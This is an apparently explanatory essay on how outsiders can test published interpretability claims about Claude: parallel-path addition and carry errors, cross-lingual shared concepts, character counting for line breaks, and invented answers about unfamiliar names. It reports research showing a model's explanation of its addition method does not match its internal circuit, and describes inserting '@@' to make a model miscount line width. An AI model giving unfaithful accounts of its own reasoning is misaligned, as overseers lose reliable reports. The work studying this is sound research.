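Neither path is enough by itself. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at three away, and 85 is the next closest, at seven away. The rough estimate could be lower without changing the answer, but if it fell below 90, the closest number would be 85. If the paths combine in this way, a mistake on the rough path that is large enough to change the answer makes it wrong by ten but leaves the last digit correct. This is a simplification, because in the model both paths raise the probabilities of many answers at once.

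The lookup feature is also active in text without a plus sign. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit and that the model uses it for more than explicit sums.

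### The mistakes each method predicts

A model that used column addition would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. If it forgot the carry, it would answer 85. The parallel method also gives 85 when its rough estimate is too low, so an answer that is off by ten does not show which method the model used.

The direction of the error is more informative. A column adder can miss a carry only where there is one, which makes its answer too small, and can add a false carry only where there is none, which makes its answer too large. A rough estimate can be too high or too low on any problem.

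| Method | Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 (95) | Likely wrong answers to 32 + 54 (86) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel paths | 85 or 105 | 76 or 96 |
| Column addition with one carry mistake | 85 | 96 |
| Memorised answers | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern |

If the model had memorised the answers, its mistakes should have little to do with carrying. They would depend more on how often each sum appeared in the training text, and the last digit would often be wrong too.

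An answer of 105 to the first sum would therefore favour the parallel method. A lack of such answers would be weaker evidence against it, because the rough path might be biased towards low estimates. If the path used only the tens digits, it would place the sum of a thirty-something and a fifty-something between 80 and 98, and might estimate 89. The closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is also the answer a missed carry would give. Claude's rough path must use more than the tens digits, since Claude gets this sum right, but the path could have a milder form of the same bias.

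The last digits help distinguish these cases. A column adder that forgets carries at random should forget them as often when the last digits add up to 10 as when they add up to 18. The biased rough path should do worst when they add up to 0 or 18, because those totals are furthest from the average of 9.

### Ten thousand long sums

The largest published study of addition errors in closed models is *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). The team asked models "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They generated 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length. Accuracy fell well below 100% on the longer sums for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Even that version sometimes failed to use the code tool or miscopied its result.

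The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer beginning 567900 counts as a misalignment error. The test allows shifts of up to ten places and requires the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.

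In a close-carry error, the model gets a borderline carry wrong. The researchers find the first wrong digit from the left and add up the column to its right, including any carry into it. The error is a close-carry error if the digit is one too large and the column adds up to 9, or if the digit is one too small and the column adds up to 10. For example, 11 + 19 is 30, and the right-hand column adds up to 10, so an answer in the twenties is a close-carry error.

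Misalignments and close carries together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors are close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini's are misalignments.

If errors had nothing to do with carrying, only about 2% of them would be close carries, because about 20% of columns are borderline and a random wrong digit is off by one in the required direction about one time in nine. The high share among Claude's errors is strong evidence that its mistakes on long sums are related to carrying, although nobody would have expected it to memorise sixty-digit sums.

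Bie and colleagues also tested whether these mistakes are independent of each other. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, it would get 15 borderline carries right 46% of the time. The team chose problems with exactly 15, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many carries each AI model got right before its first carry error. The results were often close to this simple model's predictions, though several AI models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry.

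The paper does not report the reasoning settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can write out hidden reasoning before they reply, so some of their errors may have occurred in that text.

### Inferring the tokens from the errors

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three, particularly for long numbers. The likely reason is that its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Unless the number of digits is a multiple of three, the last token contains only one or two digits, which may make the numbers easier to misalign.

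An outsider could have noticed the pattern in GPT-5's mistakes and inferred that the model reads digits in threes. OpenAI has published the tokenizer, so anyone can confirm this. Outsiders can rarely check an inference about a closed model this way. For example, they cannot look up whether Claude stores a rhyme at the newline.

The researchers looked for the same three-digit cycle in the misalignment errors of all six models that worked without code:

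| Model | Errors explained by the two types | Three-digit cycle | Digits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Yes | Up to three, inferred from token counts |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Yes | Up to three, published |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Yes | Up to three, published |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | No | One, inferred from token counts |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | No | One, inferred from token counts |
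| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | No | One, published |

The companies' APIs report how many tokens a piece of text contains. For Claude Opus 4.1, the count rises by one for every three digits. The model also most often misaligns digits by three places, whereas the Gemini and Gemma models most often misalign them by one.

Using the errors, the team got the right answer for all six models. However, models from one company tend to use similar tokenizers, so the six results are not independent. If each of the three companies counts as one test, an uninformative method would have a one in eight chance of getting them all right. The evidence is also weaker because the team explained the cycle after finding it instead of predicting it.

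Claude's token counts don't show whether its tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right, because the counts would be the same either way. It is also unclear how the tokens affect the calculation. The models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens may help when every token holds three digits. Tokenization is a simpler property than a circuit, because it determines the model's input but not what the model does with it.

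### Testing sums done in one pass

These results are very weak evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Haiku writes 95 as a single token, so it has to finish the calculation in one pass through its layers. Claude Opus 4.1 needs about 20 tokens to write a sixty-digit answer, starting with the leftmost digits. It makes a new pass for each token and can use what it has already written. Tokens can't be misaligned when each number fits into one token. An estimate of the sum's size helps with the first few digits of a long answer but is almost useless for the middle digits. The error patterns would be about as likely whether or not the claim about Haiku is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

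A suitable test needs short sums, a model that writes the whole answer as one token, and no hidden reasoning. The tester can use a token-counting API to check that the answer is a single token, and discard any reply that used reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro would not qualify, because it apparently writes the digits 9 and 5 in separate passes.

The test can use the format from *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026), in which the prompt is "Calculate: 347+231 = " and only the first token of the reply counts. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, typically gets about 99% of these three-digit sums right. Accuracy this high leaves few errors to study. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a model with 99% accuracy would make about 100 errors, and one with 99.9% accuracy about ten.

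Pairs of three-digit numbers with a three-digit sum provide about 320,000 more problems, on which a model with 99.9% accuracy would make roughly 320 errors. However, the model may add three-digit numbers differently. When an API returns log-probabilities, a tester can keep using two-digit problems and look at the most likely wrong answers. If 105 is consistently more likely than 94 or 96 as an answer to 36 + 59, that would support the parallel method even if the model never writes 105.

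The tester should decide in advance how to classify the errors:

- whether the last digit is right
- whether the answer is off by exactly ten, and in which direction
- whether the sum involves a carry, and what its last digits add up to

Suppose 20 answers are off by exactly ten. If the rough path is unbiased, about ten of them should be errors that a single carry mistake cannot produce, such as 105 for 36 + 59. Several such errors would be strong evidence against column addition. An unbiased rough path would have only about a one in a million chance of producing none, so finding none would rule it out, but column addition or a biased rough path could still explain the result.

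### What researchers find inside open models

Several teams have studied one-pass addition directly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B favours answers between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each of these neurons adds a little support for the correct answer, 158. When the team disabled all the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

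The team also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but they gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Mistakes therefore seem to happen when the heuristics support the right answer too weakly. A wrong answer would probably share several properties with the right one, such as its approximate size or whether it is even, but there is no particular reason for it to be off by exactly ten.

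Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix. The position along a helix can represent a number's size, while the angle around it can represent a remainder, such as the last digit. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines these angles. For example, on a circle with ten steps of 36 degrees each, the digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. If a model worked this way, a small error in the angle would change the last digit by one, turning 95 into 94 or 96.

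In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. While a model was working on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. They expected the answer to become 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements changed the answer as intended in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. When the inserted units came from a sum with a carry, the model mostly changed the last digit without adding the carry to the tens. A model that handles carries separately could easily drop one and be off by ten.

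The separate heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe may be parts of digit circuits. In a small follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues found that a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one for even results belonged to the units group. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) also found that the individual digits of the sum can be read off the deeper layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and takes this as evidence of calculation rather than memorisation.

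These findings make it more likely that Claude also works on different parts of a sum in parallel. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems reasonable, which would raise confidence in that broad claim from 60% to 75%. The findings give much less support to the specific claim that one path estimates the sum's size, because in some of these models the parallel parts look more like work on separate digits.

### Different causes of the same carry error

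Carry errors on long sums can also have different causes. A model that writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, has to work out each carry before writing the digits to the right. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models calculate only one digit beyond the one they are writing. If that next column adds up to 9, the model cannot determine whether a carry from further right will turn it into 10.

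Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found evidence for a different explanation in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that was adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential":

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In their account, the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, so errors should be most common when Φ is close to a whole number. The observed errors fit this pattern, with a noise level of about 0.05. The team could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its activations along the carry direction, and borderline cases needed a smaller push.

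Both explanations predict close-carry errors, but not on exactly the same problems. The table applies each explanation to the first digit of three sums, using the noise level from Qwen3-4B. The percentages are only illustrative, because a model would probably be more accurate on such short sums.

| Sum | Carry error in first digit | Looks only one column ahead | Noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
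| 354 + 244 = 598 | 6 instead of 5 | At risk | 34% |
| 350 + 240 = 590 | 6 instead of 5 | At risk | 2% |
| 350 + 250 = 600 | 5 instead of 6 | Safe | 50% |

All three errors meet the definition used by Bie and colleagues, so the two explanations can't be told apart from their published totals. It might help to classify the errors by the digits two columns to the right. Gemma 3 would be a good model to test first, because it writes one digit per token and Bie and colleagues found that its carry errors fit the independent-error model particularly well. That close fit slightly favours limited look-ahead, since noise should make some borderline carries much more error-prone than others, but the difference could average out over a varied set of problems.

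### The model's account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for its method just after it had answered "95" in the same conversation. They traced the circuit for that answer too, and found the same features as for the bare sum. The model's explanation is partly compatible with the circuit, because both involve combining 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the researchers did not find the step of carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

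Claude may have learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contains many human explanations of addition, and most of them describe carrying. It could learn to reproduce those explanations whatever method it uses to add. If Claude would describe carrying 95% of the time whether or not it carries, its explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence about which method it uses.

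Neither Claude's explanation nor the close-carry errors of Claude Opus 4.1 do much to distinguish column addition from other methods on a two-digit sum. An outsider who knew only these two pieces of evidence might still feel fairly sure that Claude uses column addition, because the two seem to agree.

Outsiders can test how much such explanations depend on the calculation. They can insert "85" into the conversation as the model's earlier answer to 36 + 59 and ask how it got that answer. If the model describes adding the ones and carrying the 1 as confidently as before, it is explaining a calculation it never performed. If it denies having calculated 85, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have added the numbers again and detected the mistake.

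## Shared concepts across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced much the same circuit each time. Features for smallness and for opposites activate features for largeness, while other features track the prompt's language and lead the model to answer in it. The researchers claim that the middle of the circuit uses concepts shared across the three languages, and that only the input and output parts are language-specific.

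The team labelled some parts of the circuit multilingual. Those parts contained 27 features, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the features that mattered most to the answer varied a good deal between languages. Neither figure measures how much of Claude is shared across languages, because the team counted only features in parts it had already labelled multilingual.

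The swaps are stronger evidence. The team took features for synonyms from an English prompt and substituted them for the antonym features in each language. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, although the team had to set the synonym features to about four times their original strength. Swapping in features for "hot", also from an English prompt, made Claude give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

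To measure how much languages share features, the researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs and their translations, then divided the number active on both by the number active on either. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. However, the shared features act more directly on English output words than on words in other languages.

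### What sharing predicts

Asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in three languages tests almost nothing, because any competent multilingual model would answer correctly. An outsider has to test the broader claim that Claude handles most of its knowledge through shared concepts. That claim suggests three predictions:

- A fact that the model learned from German text should be available when someone asks about it in Korean.
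- A model that is wrong in one language should tend to give the same wrong answer in another, because both answers come from the same faulty knowledge.
- If sharing grows with size, larger models should be more consistent across languages.

All three claims go beyond what the antonym circuit shows. A model could use the same concept of Brad Pitt in every language and still have learned a fact about him that it recalls only when prompted in German.

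### Three measures of consistency

The simplest measure is how often a model gives the same answer to a question and its translation. This needs only the text of the replies, so it works on any closed model.

The other measures compare how a model ranks all the candidate answers. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two languages produce the same ranking and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets it out for *M* candidates as

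RankC = Σ wⱼ × P@j, with wⱼ = e^(M−j) / Σ e^(M−k)

Here P@j is the share of the top *j* answers that the two languages have in common, and both sums run from 1 to *M*. With four candidates, the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

Suppose a model ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D in English. If it swaps B and C in French, RankC is 0.88. If it instead swaps A and B, so that its top answer changes, RankC is 0.36, slightly below the average of 0.38 for two random rankings. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 for both swaps.

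Both ranking measures need log-probabilities, which few closed models return, so outsiders usually have to compare top answers.

### How accuracy inflates agreement

Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right in each of two languages, and its errors in one language are independent of its errors in the other. It will be right in both languages on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and wrong in both on 4%. On a third of that 4% it will happen to choose the same wrong option, which adds 1.3%. The two languages therefore agree on 65.3% of questions even if the model has no shared concepts at all. In general, with accuracies *a₁* and *a₂* and *m* options, the expected agreement is

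a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The expected agreement is 41% at 60% accuracy and 81% at 90% accuracy. A model can become far more consistent just by becoming more accurate, so only agreement above the expected level is informative.

Accuracy can also raise RankC, even though Qi and colleagues designed it to measure consistency independently of accuracy and its formula doesn't use the correct answers. If a model ranks the correct answer first in both languages, RankC for a four-option question is at least 0.85, however much the rest of the ranking differs.

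Even if two entirely separate mechanisms produce the answers, agreement can exceed the expected level because of the questions. Suppose the model always answers the easy half correctly and gets 60% of the rest right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the expected agreement rises from 65.3% to 70.7%. If all the errors on each hard question also go to one tempting wrong option, expected agreement reaches 76%.

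The same caution applies to shared wrong answers. Lim and colleagues tested open models on a translated version of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, answered 47.8% of questions correctly on average across languages. When it was wrong in one language, it gave the same wrong answer in another 44% of the time, compared with about 17% if its errors had been independent. Tempting options could account for the difference, since the figure would be 52% if every error went to the most tempting option. The options were labelled with letters, so a preference for a particular letter would also increase the agreement.

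Testers could control for the effect of the option letters by shuffling the options separately in each language. To estimate the effect of the questions themselves, they could compare Claude's English answers with the French answers of a similarly accurate model from another company. If Claude's English answers agree with its own French answers no more than with the other model's, that agreement is weak evidence of shared concepts.

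### Consistency in closed models

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on translations of standard benchmarks into 61 languages. GPT-4o averaged 66.9% on factual recall, 6.9 percentage points below its score in English. The gap was 2.3 points on MMLU and 11.2 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o also translated the questions, which may have made them easier for it to read.

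A small accuracy gap between languages fits the claim about shared concepts, but it doesn't establish that the model answers the same questions correctly in each language. With scores of 73.8% and 66.9%, a model could be answering anywhere from 41% to 67% of the questions correctly in both languages.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) measured consistency separately from accuracy in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They asked models, most of them closed, about facts in 13 languages. When the models answered directly in the language of the question, their answers to the same question in two languages agreed 49.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 74.1% when the models first worked through the question in each of several languages and then took a majority vote.

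To see how much of the rise came from accuracy, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They measured how often the direct answers agreed within each group, then applied those rates to the new mix of groups. This predicted 68.1% agreement, so accuracy explains about three-quarters of the rise and leaves six points unexplained.

Those six points show an effect of the prompting method. They do not establish that the models use the same concepts across languages, because the models wrote out their intermediate work. A model that translates a question into English in writing, answers it in English and translates the answer back will give more consistent answers however its concepts are organised. The claim about Claude therefore needs a test in which the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

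The study also found many facts that a model had learned but could not recall in the language of the question. For questions in Japanese, direct answers were right 39.3% of the time. Writing out reasoning in Japanese raised this to 52.6%, and letting the model reason in any language raised it to 70.6%. All these facts appear in Japanese Wikipedia, so a lack of Japanese text is unlikely to fully explain the errors.

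### Facts documented in one language

To test whether knowledge carries over between languages, a tester needs facts that the model could have learned in only one. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The researchers wrote 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other 11 languages.

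The transfer score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in a given language, out of those it answers correctly in the article's language. The published scores apparently include the article's language, where the score is 100% by definition. The table shows how the scores change when that language is removed. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right in the original language | Published transfer score | Transfer to other languages only |
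| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 35% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 10% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore carried over more than half of the facts it knew. If it had kept its languages entirely separate, it could have answered only by guessing or from documents in the other languages. Both probably happened sometimes, since the researchers did not remove questions with easily guessed answers, and people may have written about a subject in a language that has no Wikipedia article on it. Even so, guessing and such documents are unlikely to explain most of the correct answers.

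Transfer depended heavily on script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. Shared concepts should be available whatever the script, but a model that has them could still show this pattern, because many of the questions depend on an obscure name. The model has to recognise the name before it can use any concept attached to it.

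Diskind and colleagues give the example of a Japanese question about which company built a district called Preconsa. When the model worked in English, it misread the Japanese spelling as "Prikon" and found nothing. When it selected Spanish instead, it recovered the name and found the right company. The English attempt failed at reading the name, which is part of the language-specific input that the claim about Claude allows for.

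Goldman and colleagues' experiments with hints support the same conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3% without hints. Naming the original language raised it to 70.0%, and giving the title of the article in that language raised it to 75.8%. With the article itself in the prompt, the score was 96.0%. The model could therefore nearly always express the answer in the new language, and many of its failures without the article came from not finding the fact.

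Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transfer score might be twice as likely if a related model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly uses shared concepts as it would be if Haiku doesn't. In that case, seeing the score would raise a reader's confidence in the broader claim that Haiku mostly uses shared concepts from 60% to 75%.

### Do larger models share more?

The prediction about size has less support. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024) cites Qi and colleagues' finding that, in earlier models, more parameters improved accuracy in most languages but did not improve consistency. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, also found limited gains from size. In Goldman and colleagues' tests of seven Qwen 2.5 models, transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters. Making the model five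 times larger beyond that added only about seven points, although the larger models recalled more facts.

To look for an explanation, Lim and colleagues checked whether the internal state at each layer of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 was closer to the answers in the language of the question or to their English translations. In the smaller models, the middle layers were mostly closer to English, while the larger models stayed closer to the language of the question.

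Languages that a model processed more separately in this way tended to have less consistent answers. On one commonsense benchmark, the correlation was −0.9 for all three Qwen models. On a reading test, it weakened from −0.4 in the smallest model to zero in the largest, perhaps because a large model can store more facts separately in each language. Pushing the models' activations towards English made their answers in other languages more like their English answers, while pushing the activations away from English made the answers diverge and lowered accuracy. The separate processing therefore seems to cause some of the inconsistency.

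This seems to contradict the finding that features overlap more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, but the two studies measured different things. A layer can represent a shared concept while preparing the French words for it, and such a layer would look shared in one study and French in the other. The open models are also imperfect stand-ins for Claude. The results on size might have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which would lower the reader's confidence from 75% to 71%.

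### Parallel text and separate copies

A model trained on the same facts in many languages could answer consistently without sharing concepts across languages. Translated training text would also give it the same mistakes in each language. Han and colleagues trained six small models on English and Chinese with different amounts of parallel text (passages paired with their translations). More parallel text improved both accuracy and consistency, particularly when one language dominated the training data. This result fits both explanations, since parallel text repeats the same facts in each language and may also teach a model to share concepts.

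Developers can also train a model to give similar answers to a question in different languages, as Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) did with open models in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. One of them, Aya-Expanse-8B, gained 5.3 points in consistency but only half a point in accuracy. If a closed model has had this kind of training, its agreement across languages may reflect the training more than any general sharing of concepts.

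A subtler alternative explanation is that the model has separate representations for each language that happen to be arranged in the same way. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an arrangement can arise even in small models that each learned a single language from different text. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models' internal states for translations of the same sentence scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. A simple rotation of the English model's states was usually enough to find the matching sentence in another model.

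The paper also tested whether a model could use the rotated states. In one test, it replaced the German model's internal state for one country with the English model's rotated state for another. This raised the probability of the second country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random states. The paper describes this as flipping the German model's answer, but any increase in probability counted, so the model need not have named that capital.

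These results weaken any argument from similarity alone. If models that shared no training text have similar representations, one model's representations of different languages could also be similar without being shared. But the same study gives a reason to think that Claude's languages do share features. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the English states without rotating them, the results were worse than with random states. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features from an English prompt into French and Chinese prompts without rotating them, and Claude gave appropriate answers in both languages. This should not have worked if each language had its own copy of the features and the copies matched only after a rotation.

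Behaviour can also be evidence against a model keeping fully separate copies of its knowledge for each language, because a fact learned in one language would then not be available in another. It is much less useful for distinguishing shared concepts from hidden translation. Goldman and colleagues point out that a model could pass their test either by storing knowledge in a language-neutral form or by translating it internally when asked.

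A cleaner test of transfer would use invented facts, like those in the experiments on two-step recall. A tester could use a fine-tuning service to teach a model, in French only, that an invented woman keeps bees in Lisbon, and then ask about her in English and Chinese. The training data could also include her name in both scripts, without the fact, so that the model is more likely to recognise it. Qi and colleagues did something similar by editing facts directly into models. The new facts carried over only to languages whose RankC with English was high, so the result might depend on which languages the tester chooses.

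### What inconsistency would refute

If Claude answers a question correctly in German but not in Korean, it cannot use that fact equally well in both languages. This is evidence against the claim that all its knowledge is language-neutral, but Lindsey and colleagues did not make that claim. It is only weak evidence against the antonym circuit, because the model may have failed to recognise a name, or stored a fact in a way that Korean wording does not retrieve, and still have used shared concepts for the rest of the question. Ai and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from open models, finding that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not enough to produce them.

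Models can also answer differently in two languages even when they have understood the same information in both. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. They asked about events after each model's training data ended, so the answers had to come from the articles. When only the non-English article contained the fact, the closed models found it about equally often whichever language the question was in. When the two articles disagreed, the models tended to follow the one in the question's language.

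The closed models could evidently read both articles, so their conflicting answers reflected a choice between sources. The experiment used articles in the prompt, but a similar preference could affect remembered facts. A model that learned one date for a battle from French sources and another from English ones might give the first date when asked in French and the second when asked in English, while using a single concept of the battle.

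Inconsistent answers would be stronger evidence against shared concepts if the tester had already ruled out these explanations. Suppose a model correctly names the invented beekeeper's city in French, recognises her name in English and has seen no conflicting account, but does no better than chance when asked for the city in English. If this happened with hundreds of invented facts, even between languages with the same script, it would be strong evidence that new knowledge doesn't transfer from the language in which the model learned it.

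## Line breaks and unfamiliar names: predictions drawn from two reported circuits

A test of a claim about a model's internals is more informative if its predicted result would be surprising without the claim. Consistent answers in two languages are a less informative test of shared concepts, because most people would expect them from a good multilingual model anyway. Two circuits that Anthropic has reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku lead to more surprising predictions. One implies that typing @@ into a paragraph can make the model misjudge where a line should end. The other implies that the model invents more about people whose names it recognises slightly than about people whose names it doesn't recognise.

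### How Claude judges that a line is full

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word will not fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the text stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". The current line already has 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

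The researchers describe four steps:

1. **Counting characters.** Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last newline. They multiply this by an average length of about four characters and correct for long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.
2. **Measuring the width.** At each newline, a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous newline.
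3. **Comparing the two.** "Boundary heads" attend to the previous newline when the current count is slightly below the width. One such head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several with different offsets.
4. **Checking the next word.** Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a newline.

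Ten features represent the character count, each active over an overlapping range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The representation is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters when the team read it with probes. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activations for 42 characters with average activations for other counts. They did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

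### Making the model misjudge a line

The team also found that in git diffs, which record changes to code, some of the counting heads attend from a newline to the marker @@ instead of to the previous newline. If these heads did the same in ordinary prose, @@ should interfere with the model's line breaks.

The researchers disrupted the newline prediction by inserting @@ into the aluminum passage without changing the line length. They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same place. The probability of a newline was 0.79 without an insertion. Most sequences changed it moderately and usually left a newline as the most likely next token. Seven had a much larger effect, including @@, >> and a pair of vertical bars, and most of the seven resemble code or delimiters. Sequences that received more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the newline prediction more.

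Odd characters in general therefore can't explain the result. A more serious alternative is that delimiters make the passage look like code, so the model stops predicting prose wrapped at 50 characters. It would then fail to predict the line break even if it had counted correctly. The attention measurements favour miscounting, but an API user can't repeat them.

Outsiders can repeat another of the team's experiments. The team inserted @@ in one of two texts and asked the model directly which text was shorter. The model seemed to judge the text containing @@ by the part after it, and chose the other text as shorter when that part was the longer of the two. A resemblance to code does not obviously explain this.

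### Repeating the test through an API

Anthropic no longer serves Claude 3.5 Haiku, so an outsider has to test a successor that still accepts prefill, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it may count characters differently. The tester prefills the unfinished passage and counts how often the model continues with a newline. Claude 3.5 Haiku needed about three lines to adapt to a new width, so passages with more complete lines should give a steadier baseline.

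The tester would compare:

- the passage with no insertion
- the passage with @@
- the passage with pairs of letters, such as "kk" and "qz", in the same place
- the "tin" version with @@, where the model should still write "tin"

The letter pairs control for the extra length and strangeness of the insertion. The "tin" version checks whether @@ simply disrupts the sentence. Suppose the model broke the line in 65% of replies with letter pairs and 30% with @@ (invented figures). About 30 samples of each, spread over many passages, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

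To tell whether errors come from miscounting or from the text's resemblance to code, the tester could put @@ on its own line above the passage. The text would still look like code, but the model would have no reason to restart its count in the current line. The tester could also move @@ along the current line. If the model counts from the @@, placing it later should lower the count, so the model should write longer words that run past the limit.

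An open model would be a good place to try this design first, because the tester could also inspect its attention heads. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) measured how well open models predict newlines in text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B got 77.9% of them right, while the older GPT-2 models got at most 19.7%. Pythia-410m reached 63.8% despite being smaller than the largest GPT-2, so size does not explain the gap. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text matters more.

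The character count could also be read from Gemma-2-9B's activations. It was clearest in layer 11, whereas Claude's count is already clear in the first two layers. T-Tech did not test the effect of @@. Finding no effect in Gemma would be weak evidence about Claude, because the effect depends on particular heads serving two purposes, and Gemma's heads may divide these functions differently.

### Refusal as the default

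The second circuit concerns invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it had no record of him. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

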